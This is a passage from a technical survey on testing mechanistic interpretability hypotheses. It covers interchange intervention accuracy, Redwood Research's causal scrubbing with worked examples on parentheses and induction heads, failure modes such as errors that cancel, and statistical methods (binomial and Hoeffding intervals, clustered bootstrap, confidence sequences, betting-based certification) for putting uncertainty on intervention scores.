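Their main example is GPT-2 small, trained further until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, without error. The researchers could find separate sites for the three numbers up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, algorithms that hold X+Y or another partial result fit some swaps but not others. The network did not seem to move from one step to the next at the same layer for every input.

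Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different algorithms. A combined algorithm might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and compute the total directly when X is larger. The direct computation is a *trivial* model, because its one intermediate variable is the answer itself. It scored 100% in every layer, but this score doesn't show which steps the network uses to reach the answer. The researchers measure the *strength* of a combined hypothesis as the share of inputs that it assigns to a nontrivial algorithm.

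To choose the assignment, they first run the swaps between all pairs of inputs. They then pick a minimum IIA and, for each algorithm, collect as many inputs as possible while keeping the average IIA over pairs within the group above that minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

The gains were clearest in a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". There were 64 possible inputs. At a required IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs, but two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs, whether alone or combined.

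An 80% threshold thus could not separate the candidates, probably in large part because the baseline is high. Suppose the variable is X, with any negation already applied. It differs between a random base and source half the time, and the difference changes the final answer only half the time, because "X and false" is false whatever X is, and "X or true" is true. A site with no effect on the output therefore scores 75%, and an IIA of 80% corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.2.

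The procedure for combining algorithms returns lists of inputs rather than a rule, so it does not predict which algorithm will apply to an untested input. It also checks only swaps within a group, so with two groups of equal size, about half of all possible pairs would go unscored. A combined algorithm with more pieces can fit better simply because it is more flexible, so the improvement is most convincing when the groups correspond to a recognizable property of the inputs.

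### Levels that researchers have treated as support

When Geiger and colleagues introduced the formula, they wrote that a higher IIA gives more "license to reason" about the algorithm instead of the network. They did not set a cutoff, and published studies have described similar scores quite differently.

| Study | Task and network | Interventions | IIA | Baseline or comparison | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
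| *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2021 | Relations between sentences, BERT | 1,000,000 pairs per site | No average; size of the largest group without failures | LSTM, and BERT without training on the task | "partially realizes" |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Logical "and", two neurons | All 32 | 81.25% | 75% for an inert site | "not a causal abstraction" |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2023 | Hierarchical equality, small network | 640,000 training examples | 99–100% in the best settings | 50% | "truly implements" |
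| Geiger and colleagues, 2023 | Entailment and negation, BERT | 24,000 training examples | 100% | 96% for an algorithm that stores one word | "perfect alignment" |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Price between two bounds, Alpaca | Random pairs, best of three runs | 85% or more | 50%; task accuracy 85% | "highly accurate hypotheses" |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Same task, two other algorithms | Same procedure | About 72% | 60%; task accuracy 85% | "inaccurate hypotheses" |
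| Pîslar and colleagues, 2025 | Logical expressions, GPT-2 small | About 4,000 pairs | 100% on up to 88% of inputs | Half the inputs or fewer for single algorithms | "stronger interpretability hypotheses" |
| Chang and colleagues, 2026 | Hierarchical equality, small network | Four sets of 1,000 pairs | 99.3% | 50% for an inert site | "accurate, compact handles" |
| Chang and colleagues, 2026 | Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | 200 pairs per variable | 86.1% | 0% for an inert site; 89.6% for a slower method | "accurate gradient-free handles" |
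| Feucht and colleagues, 2026 | Months, weekdays and hours, Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs of prompts (288 possible prompts for months) | Over 95% | About 80 points lower after the key layer, for months | "strong evidence" |

The two results near 85% show why a score should be reported with its baseline. Alpaca's result was good because it matched the model's accuracy on the task. The multiple-choice result is an average over pairs in which the variable always changed, so a site where intervening had no effect would have scored zero. In that study, a "handle" is a procedure for changing a variable's value in the network. Chang and colleagues state that a high IIA does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

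Feucht and colleagues rely on a contrast between layers as well as on a high score. Before the key layer, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer. Immediately after that layer, the swap mostly failed, which fits the idea that the layer combines the month with the number to add. A high score at every layer would have given less information about where the addition takes place.

Geiger and colleagues reported two results in 2023 that had almost identical scores but led to different conclusions. In the entailment task, one variable records whether a word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The site for that variable reached an IIA of 100%. The researchers then searched that site for a part that held only the identity of one word, and found one with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that the site stored the two words rather than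 the relation between them. The same check on the site for P in hierarchical equality scored about 50%, no better than chance. The claim that the network "truly implements" the algorithm depends on both this check and the near-perfect IIA.

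## Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one or two variables at a time. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a way to test every part of a hypothesis at once and summarize the result in a single number. If a hypothesis is right, many of the network's activations should be interchangeable. For example, a site that holds only P should work equally well with its activations from any other input that has the same P. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements together, using randomly chosen inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

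### From a hypothesis to permitted swaps

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the algorithm, and a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to a site in the network. If one variable feeds another, the first variable's site must feed the second's. The mapping specifies where the network holds each value but not how the network encodes it. Researchers may redraw the network's graph first, for instance by splitting a head's output into two parts that sum to the original, as long as the new graph computes the same function.

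The hypothesis then permits two kinds of swap:

- A site may take its activation from any input on which its variable has the same value.
- Anything that the hypothesis leaves out may take its activation from any input at all.

Redwood Research's toy example is a network that takes three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and should output True if z1 or z2 is greater than 3. Three components, A, B and C, each take all three numbers as input, and a fourth, D, combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A computes whether z1 > 3, B computes whether z2 > 3, D outputs True if either holds, and C is irrelevant.

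The procedure works backward from the output:

```
one run:
    draw a reference input x and note its correct label
    draw x′ from the inputs for which the algorithm gives the same answer as for x
    compare scrub(answer, x′) with the label of x

scrub(variable V, input x):
    if V is one of the input numbers: return its value in x
    draw a random input r
    for each part of the network that feeds V's site:
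        if it is the site of a variable U that feeds V in the algorithm:
            draw x′ from the inputs with the same value of U as x
            use scrub(U, x′)
        otherwise:
            use the activation it takes on r
    return what V's site computes from these activations
```

Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 7 and the reference input is (5, 6, 7), whose label is True. One run might make these draws:

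| Part of the network | What the new input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | Answer is True | (7, 0, 4) |
| A | z1 > 3, as in (7, 0, 4) | (4, 2, 6) |
| B | z2 ≤ 3, as in (7, 0, 4) | (6, 1, 0) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 3, 5) |
| z2 and z3 as read by A | Nothing | (1, 7, 2) |
| z1 and z3 as read by B | Nothing | (2, 5, 3) |

A therefore runs on (4, 7, 2), B on (2, 1, 3) and C on (0, 3, 5). If the hypothesis is correct, A produces the activation for True, B produces the activation for False, and D outputs True, which matches the label. This run combines numbers from five different inputs, none of which is the reference input. If A also depended on z2, or D on C, some runs would give the wrong output.

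Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because a hypothesis usually implies only that the component carries no relevant information about the current input, not that later layers could do without it. A random replacement removes that information but keeps the range of values that later layers normally receive.

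### The share of loss recovered

The *loss* is a number that measures how bad a network's predictions are, so lower is better. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* defines a score that compares three losses:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The original loss is the unmodified network's loss. To get the random loss, the researcher keeps the network's outputs but shuffles the labels, so that each output is scored against another input's label. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if the scrubbed network's average loss equals the random loss.

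In the toy example, let the loss be the share of wrong answers, and let all numbers be equally likely. The original network makes no mistakes. It outputs True on three quarters of the inputs, so after shuffling, outputs and labels disagree in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5% of cases. Suppose a researcher notices only A and proposes that the network outputs True exactly when z1 exceeds 3. Scrubbing then gives B a random input. In the half of cases where z1 exceeds 3, the network still correctly outputs True. In the other half, its output depends on an unrelated z2 and is wrong half the time. The scrubbed loss is therefore 25%, and the score is (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375 = 33%.

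A network that always answered True would also be wrong on 25% of the inputs, so the zero point of the scale is below what one could achieve without looking at the input. Redwood Research chose this zero point because the aim is to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and someone with no explanation would have to treat those guesses as unrelated to the inputs. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so the appendix describes it as an aid for comparing losses and not as a meaningful fraction.

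### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The network was almost perfect on the researchers' random strings, with a loss of 0.0003. From earlier work, they believed that three attention heads passed the important information to the output. They thought two of these heads checked whether the string had as many opening as closing parentheses, and the third checked whether the nesting depth ever became negative, as it does in "())(".

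This first version of the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Plots of the heads' outputs suggested that the first two heads also responded to whether the string began with an opening parenthesis, and adding this check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. Without the second score for comparison, 88% would not have looked like a sign of error. Most random strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses also begin with an opening parenthesis or fail another test, so most of the swaps permitted by a slightly wrong description of a head have little effect on the loss.

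The researchers then added claims about where the heads get their information. One was that the first two heads depend only on the first position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses. Another was that the third head reads a separate depth check at every position.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, without the check on the first parenthesis | 88% |
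| Three heads, with that check | 93% |
| The same, plus the source of the first two heads' information | 88% |
| The same, plus the source of the third head's information | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so small inaccuracies add up. The last hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were "reasonably, but not completely, accurate".

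The figure of 72% makes the scrubbed loss of 1.22 seem better than it is, because it is measured against a random loss of 4.30. The random loss was that high because the network was very confident and was penalized heavily whenever its output was paired with the wrong label. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance would have given a loss of 0.57, or 87% on the same scale. The percentage also doesn't show that the scrubbed network still separated balanced from unbalanced strings to some extent, which a constant prediction can't do, or that its high loss came partly from confident errors.

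### Induction

The second application concerned induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", "Curie" is a good guess for the next word. According to the usual explanation, a head in an early layer records at each token the token before it. A later *induction head* finds the token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies that token to the output.

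*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this explanation in a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each. The researchers used web text and kept only the positions where the current token was of a kind that often makes induction useful. The model's loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads activations from unrelated text. They used 0.213 as the zero point instead of the loss with shuffled labels, so percentages from the two applications are not comparable.

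The simple explanation makes three claims about an induction head:

- What it searches for depends only on the current token.
- What it matches against comes only from the head that records previous tokens.
- What it copies depends only on the token it has found.

These claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The low score for the first claim in particular suggested that the search used more than the current token, so the researchers looked for the missing information.

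| Change to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None (the simple explanation) | 35% |
| Include all first-layer heads, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Let the search and the match use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads as they are | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
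| Add special cases for tokens such as quotation marks | 89% |

The researchers kept revising after one version scored 91%, because that version left four heads unexplained. The next version was more specific but scored lower. The table shows a tradeoff between score and detail, and even the last version is far more complicated than the explanation that scored 35%. Because the researchers used the score to guide their revisions, the final figures are probably somewhat too high.

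### Errors that cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tested the method on small computations with known mechanisms. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and the paper scored hypotheses for all 24 possible orders. Orders equivalent to the true one had a scrubbed loss of zero. The loss increased with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis.

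They also found false hypotheses that passed. In one case the task is to add a list of numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1. The computation adds all of them correctly but then adds 2, so its answer is always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

| Last number | Replaced with | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
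| Either | The same value | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2. The random baseline is 6, so the score is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%, even though half of the outputs changed. Scheurer and colleagues point out that such cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because the swaps can then improve some answers. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs.

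One could also compare the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones, which in this example would show an average change of 1. *Causal Scrubbing* considers this option but prefers the average loss, because networks contain random interference between features, and a hypothesis about why a network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce it. In a discussion below the paper's appendix, one author added that matching outputs would not rule out every incomplete hypothesis. If two components each contribute the same amount and a third subtracts that amount, a hypothesis that names only one of the first two matches the output perfectly.

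A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* objected that what looks like noise on one dataset may matter on another. A circuit that handles rare exceptions might have no net effect on the average loss on the test data but still determine the network's behavior on other data. If an explanation is meant to predict behavior on new inputs, this is a strong reason to compare outputs as well as losses.

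### Vague hypotheses and misleading gains

A hypothesis that makes fewer claims permits fewer swaps and so has fewer chances to fail. In the toy example, suppose the hypothesis is only that the network somehow computes whether z1 or z2 exceeds 3. Scrubbing would swap the network's answer for its answer on another input with the same result, and the score would be 100% whatever A, B and C do. Scheurer and colleagues compare this to the claim that part of a network sorts a list, which is true whichever sorting algorithm it uses. Breaking the claim into the steps of a particular algorithm would make it testable.

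Adding detail to a hypothesis can also raise its score. When a hypothesis omits a real connection between two parts of a network, scrubbing can break that connection and improve performance. In the parenthesis experiments, the researchers divided the input to the third head into several parts and let each part come from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, but its score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the strings diluted faint evidence of imbalance that the original hypothesis did not account for. The researchers did not accept the gain as legitimate.

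The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* gives a more extreme, invented case. A model is asked for the last binary digit of a scrambled number, which it can't compute. In easy rounds a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so it guesses. In hard rounds a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" for 0 points. It averages 0.25 points per round. The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds and computes the correct answer in hard ones. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing a hard round draws an easy round half the time, always one in which the model's guess matches the hard round's correct answer. These draws earn 10 points each and raise the average to about 2.6. Such a large gain would look suspicious on its own, but in a bigger hypothesis it could hide losses elsewhere.

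As a remedy, the authors proposed an adversarial test in which a second person or an algorithm tries to add details to the hypothesis that change the score substantially. If the attempt succeeds, the original hypothesis left out something important. The authors did not know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. A simpler version of the test looks for the worst swap that the hypothesis permits. In the addition example, always replacing the last number with 1 gives an average error of 3, and the score falls from 100% to 75%.

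### What the authors later made of the scores

Passing the test is weak support for a hypothesis, because false hypotheses can make true predictions and other hypotheses may predict the same result. Failing it indicates a problem with the hypothesis. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and now preferred to describe it as a way to derive a demanding prediction from a hypothesis.

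Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret. A few months after *Causal Scrubbing* was published, one of its authors wrote in the comments that they no longer knew what the numbers meant. The author would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored something like 95%, but the actual results could have come from explanations that were good enough or from ones too incomplete to be useful. The author suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

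Buck Shlegeris, who wrote another comment and helped develop the method, later reviewed the work as a whole. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behavior one has explained. He thought the main contribution was a negative result, because the experiments showed that popular explanations were substantially incomplete. This helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. He believed nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. He also thought the work had had little influence, though another commenter disagreed.

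### Comparison with interchange interventions

*A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) identifies several differences between causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. An interchange intervention may change the value of a variable, whereas causal scrubbing permits only swaps that leave the algorithm's variables unchanged. After making these swaps, the researcher checks whether the network's average performance stays the same. The algorithm determines which swaps to make, but its output is not used in this comparison.

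The two tests can therefore disagree completely. For example, the hand-built network for hierarchical equality computes (P=Q), but a researcher might propose an algorithm that computes the same P and Q and then answers (P≠Q). Two inputs have the same value of (P≠Q) exactly when they have the same value of (P=Q), so the false algorithm permits the same swaps as the correct one and recovers 100% of the loss. Its IIA is 0%, because after every interchange intervention the network gives the opposite of the predicted answer. A researcher would notice this mistake on ordinary inputs, but it shows that causal scrubbing tests only which inputs an algorithm treats as equivalent.

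Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it makes a separate copy of a site for each later component that reads it. Imagine a variant of the hierarchical equality network in which two components read the site for P, and the answer is right only if both receive the same pair of values. An interchange intervention puts one pair into the site, so both components always receive the same pair. Causal scrubbing can give (1, 0) to one and (0, 1) to the other, since both pairs mean that P is False, and the network then gives the wrong answer.

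Causal scrubbing recomputes a shared value for every route from it to the output, so the compute needed for one run can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A single interchange intervention takes about as much compute as running the network normally. Jenner and colleagues expect the two methods to agree in most practical cases, but they don't measure how often.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

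Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as popular ways to check a causal claim about a circuit. But recent studies more often borrow parts of causal scrubbing than run the whole procedure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) says causal scrubbing helped make replacing activations with those from other inputs a common alternative to replacing them with averages in ablation experiments.

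*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to understand, but even these circuits did not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Replacing the activations outside a circuit with randomly drawn ones reduced the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages, even without any swaps inside the circuit. The paper used averages and described full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

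The term "causal scrubbing" is also used more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies it to an experiment on a model that decodes spoken, mimed and imagined speech from brain signals. The researchers kept a small group of activations from one recording and replaced the rest with activations from another recording chosen at random. This tests whether the small group is sufficient for decoding, but it involves no algorithm with variables and no recursive swaps.

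*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) searches for the worst permitted replacement when dividing a model's weights into components. On any given input, ablating any combination of the unimportant components should leave the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to try, so the researchers train the decomposition on random ones and on ones that an optimizer selects to change the output most. They compare the model's outputs before and after ablation on each input, so improvements on some inputs cannot offset errors on others.

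## Uncertainty from a finite sample of interventions

Researchers usually run only a sample of the possible swaps, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. How far the reported score may be from the true average depends on the number of tests, how many inputs they share, and how the researcher decided when to stop testing.

### The average that a score estimates

An interval needs a target. Let X be an input drawn from a stated input distribution, I an intervention drawn from a stated intervention distribution, and score(X, I) a number between 0 and 1. The target is the expected value

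θ = E[score(X, I)]

A reported IIA, whose individual scores are all 0 or 1, is an estimate of θ, and changing either distribution changes θ.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in ordinary tests of language models as a random draw from a larger, unseen population. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate of the second has a wider interval because it also depends on which questions were chosen. The same distinction applies to interventions. If a researcher runs every possible swap among 50 prompts, the average over those prompts has no sampling error, but a claim about how the network handles sentences of that kind in general still does.

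### Intervals for a single score

Suppose a researcher draws 500 pairs independently and the network agrees with the algorithm on 460, an IIA of 92%. The exact 95% binomial interval for the true rate is 89.3% to 94.2%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the probability of 460 or more agreements would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the probability of 460 or fewer would be 2.5%.

Many researchers instead use the normal approximation, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and the true average. Here the approximation gives 89.6% to 94.4%, which is close to the exact interval, but it is unreliable for small samples and scores near 100%. If 20 out of 20 swaps succeed, the approximate interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the exact interval runs from 83% to 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on language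 model tests, advises against using the approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The exact interval requires scores that are either 0 or 1. For scores in between, such as the fraction of a behavior that a patch restores, one can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

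of θ, where n is the number of independent tests. For n = 500 and δ = 0.05 this half-width is 0.061, so the interval for the same result is 85.9% to 98.1%. It is more than twice as wide as the exact interval because it allows for the most variable scores possible, however consistent the observed ones are.

Solving for n gives the number of tests to plan for.

| Desired half-width | Pairs needed, Hoeffding | Pairs needed, normal approximation at 92% |
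|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 740 | about 110 |
| 0.02 | about 4,600 | about 710 |
| 0.01 | about 18,400 | about 2,800 |

Correcting for a high baseline also widens the interval. If an inert site would score 80% and the ceiling is 100%, an IIA of 92% on 500 pairs becomes a rescaled score of 0.6, with an exact interval of 0.46 to 0.71. The researcher would know only that the site does roughly half to three quarters of what the algorithm requires.

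### What zero failures leave open

Exact abstraction requires every allowed intervention to succeed, and a random sample can establish this only if it happens to cover every case. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this probability is about 5%, so 3,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, gives the general rule that after zero events in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the event rate is about 3/n.

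The hand-built equality network has an error rate below that limit. With whole-number inputs from 0 to 200, it is wrong on about one input in a million. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would have a 99.7% chance of containing no errors, and a researcher would need to sample about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

### Pairs that share inputs or templates

All these intervals assume independent tests. Suppose a researcher builds 500 pairs from 10 base inputs, each combined with 50 sources, and that swaps always fail on a tenth of all possible base inputs and always succeed on the rest. The 50 results for each base are then identical, so the experiment has only 10 independent observations. The standard error of the success rate is 0.095, while the formula for 500 independent pairs gives 0.013.

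Results in the same group are usually only partly alike. For equal groups of m tests, with correlation ρ between two results in the same group, the variance of the average increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 500 pairs from 10 sentence templates and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 500 pairs are equivalent to about 85 independent ones. The half-width of the interval around 92% grows from 0.024 to 0.058. Filling the same ten templates with more names would never raise the equivalent number of independent pairs above 100.

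Miller measured the effect on real language model tests by computing *clustered* standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on another reading test. The number of questions per group isn't enough to predict the size of the correction, so it has to be estimated from the data.

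Whether templates count as groups depends on the claim. If a researcher draws each pair's template at random from a set of ten and makes a claim only about those ten, the ordinary interval is valid. If the claim is about indirect object identification in general, the ten templates are a small sample of the possible templates and count as groups.

Resampling, or *bootstrapping*, gives an interval without a formula for the correlations. To resample by template:

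1. Draw ten templates at random from the ten, with repeats allowed.
2. Take all the pairs from each drawn template, as many times as the template came up.
3. Compute the IIA.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Base–source pairs can overlap by sharing a base or a source. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this structure in film ratings, where each rating belongs to a customer and a film. His method arranges the results in a grid, resamples rows and columns separately, and keeps the cells where the sampled rows and columns intersect. For interventions, the rows would be bases and the columns sources. If a base is drawn A times and a source B times, their pair enters the new sample A × B times (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018).

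Owen also calculated that, in a full grid of 20 bases and 25 sources, resampling individual pairs understates the variance due to differences between bases by a factor of about 25, because each base appears in 25 pairs. The pigeonhole method slightly overstates the variance, because it counts the variance specific to each pair three times. If failures depend mostly on particular combinations of base and source, the interval can be up to 1.7 times too wide. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for such data.

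A guaranteed bound also exists when researchers run all pairs from one set of inputs, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* did with 1,000 examples and a million swaps. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states Hoeffding's result that an average over all pairs of n independent inputs satisfies the same inequality as an average over n/2 independent pairs. For 1,000 inputs, the half-width is 0.061, the same as for 500 separately drawn pairs. Treating the million swaps as independent would give 0.0014. *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) sets out the argument, which splits the inputs into 500 pairs with no input in common and then averages over all ways of splitting them. The full million swaps may well give a more accurate estimate than 500 pairs, but this bound is no tighter for them. If each test uses three inputs, because the researcher swaps two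 variables from separate sources, the bound for 1,000 inputs is the same as for 333 independent tests.

Few interpretability papers make any of these adjustments. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuits. They propose resampling the input pairs and repeating the whole circuit search each time, which also captures uncertainty about which components the search selects.

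### Checking until the result looks good

The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. Researchers often instead check the score after, for example, 100 swaps, run some more, check again, and stop once the interval lies above the level they hoped for. Each check is another chance for a lucky run of swaps to push the interval too high, which would lead the researcher to stop and report it.

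*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys to measure how often repeated checking produces a false positive. In each survey, people chose between invented political candidates whose attributes had no effect on the choices, and a p-value was computed after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. In about 35% of the surveys, the standard p-value fell to 0.05 or below at some point, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported an effect that did not exist. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same problem in commercial website experiments, where companies watch results as they arrive.

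A *confidence sequence* solves it by requiring more of the intervals. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary confidence interval is correct with probability 1 − δ only for one sample size n at a time. In a confidence sequence, the intervals for all n are correct together with probability 1 − δ, so the interval at which the researcher stops is correct with at least that probability, whatever the reason for stopping.

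*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to tests of interpretability claims. The simplest version gives the n-th interval an error allowance of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). The allowances for all n add up to δ, so Hoeffding's inequality with δₙ in place of δ yields a valid sequence. For 460 agreements in 500 pairs, the half-width grows from 0.061 to 0.129, and the researcher can claim only that the IIA is at least 79%. More refined sequences give narrower intervals. Howard and colleagues found one that stayed under twice the width of the normal approximation across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

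The survey simulation used a confidence sequence and clustered by respondent, since each respondent made several choices. This combination kept the false positive rate below 5%. An interpretability researcher who reuses templates and monitors results as they come in would need the same combination. Asiaee's guarantees assume a fresh, independent input for every test, so they alone don't show that a result holds for new templates.

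### Intervals from betting

Hoeffding's interval has the same half-width whether the network always agrees with the algorithm or agrees half the time. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed intervals that are narrower when the scores vary little.

To test whether the true average could be some value m, imagine starting with $1 and betting on each new score before seeing it. The payoffs are fair if the average really is m. After n scores B₁, …, Bₙ, the money is

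K(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

where λₜ is the size of the t-th bet, chosen from earlier scores only. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If the money reaches $20, the researcher can therefore reject m, and the values not yet rejected form a 95% confidence sequence.

With m = 0.90 and a constant bet of ½, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the network agrees 90% of the time, the expected amount of money stays the same after each test, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If it always agrees, $1 grows to more than $20 after 62 tests. One failure cancels the gains from about 12 agreements.

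Asiaee says that a result *certifies* a level when the lower end of the confidence sequence reaches it. The experiments use levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which are conventional round numbers. Asiaee's method adjusts the bets as results come in but never lets them exceed ½, so it needs at least 62 tests to establish an average above 0.90. The simple Hoeffding sequence needs 889, even with no failures.

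In 500 simulated runs, the program checked the interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting interval contained the true average in 96.6% of runs, and the Hoeffding version contained it in all of them. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies similar methods to the different question of whether ablating a feature extracted from a language model changes the model's behavior, and adds a correction for testing many features.

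### Searching for failures without changing the target

After finding a failure, a researcher naturally wants to try more interventions like it. A plain average over the results would then be too low, because failing cases would be overrepresented. Asiaee corrects this with *importance weights*. With probability 1 − α the researcher draws from the declared intervention distribution, and with probability α from a search distribution that favors suspected failures. Each score then gets the weight

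w = (probability under the declared distribution) / (probability under the mixture)

Suppose that 1% of interventions are of a rare kind that always fails and the rest always succeed. If the search distribution draws only the rare kind and α is 0.3, 30.7% of tests are of that kind. Each failure has weight 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, so the weighted failure rate is 0.307 × 0.033 = 1%, which matches the true rate. In 1,000 tests, the researcher sees about 307 failures instead of 10. The weights can never exceed 1/(1 − α), here 1.43, which limits how wide the interval can get. The search distribution may depend on all earlier results, but the researcher has to fix it before seeing the next result.

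This example assumes that the researcher knows exactly where to search. In Asiaee's comparison, with five runs per method, searching did not lower the median number of tests on either of two tasks. The first was to show that an abstraction with a true score of about 0.55 was below 0.70. Ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests, a search guided by earlier failures took 118, and a search fixed in advance took 201. The second was to certify a score of at least 0.90 for an abstraction that scored about 0.92, which took 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 tests respectively. Nearly half the interventions in the first task failed, so failures were easy to find without a search. Asiaee did not run the comparison on rare failures, where weighting should help most.

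### Compressed networks for reading digits

Asiaee's first experiment used a small network that recognizes MNIST handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The "abstractions" were smaller versions of the same network, so the experiment tested compression rather than a human-readable algorithm. Each kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in the second hidden layer. One method removed the neurons whose activations varied least, another removed neurons at random, a third, "soft" replacement, merged neurons using learned linear maps, and a fourth, hard pruning, set neurons to zero.

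In each test, Asiaee drew two images and copied each kept coordinate from one image's run into the other's with probability p. Asiaee did this identically in the full and reduced networks and scored the test 1 if both then predicted the same digit. The table gives the average scores and the number of tests needed to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1, with a maximum of 10,000.

| Reduced network | Score, p = 0.5 | Score, p = 0.1 | Tests, betting | Tests, Hoeffding |
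|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based, 256 neurons | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Soft, 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Soft, 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 | 131 | 3,393 |
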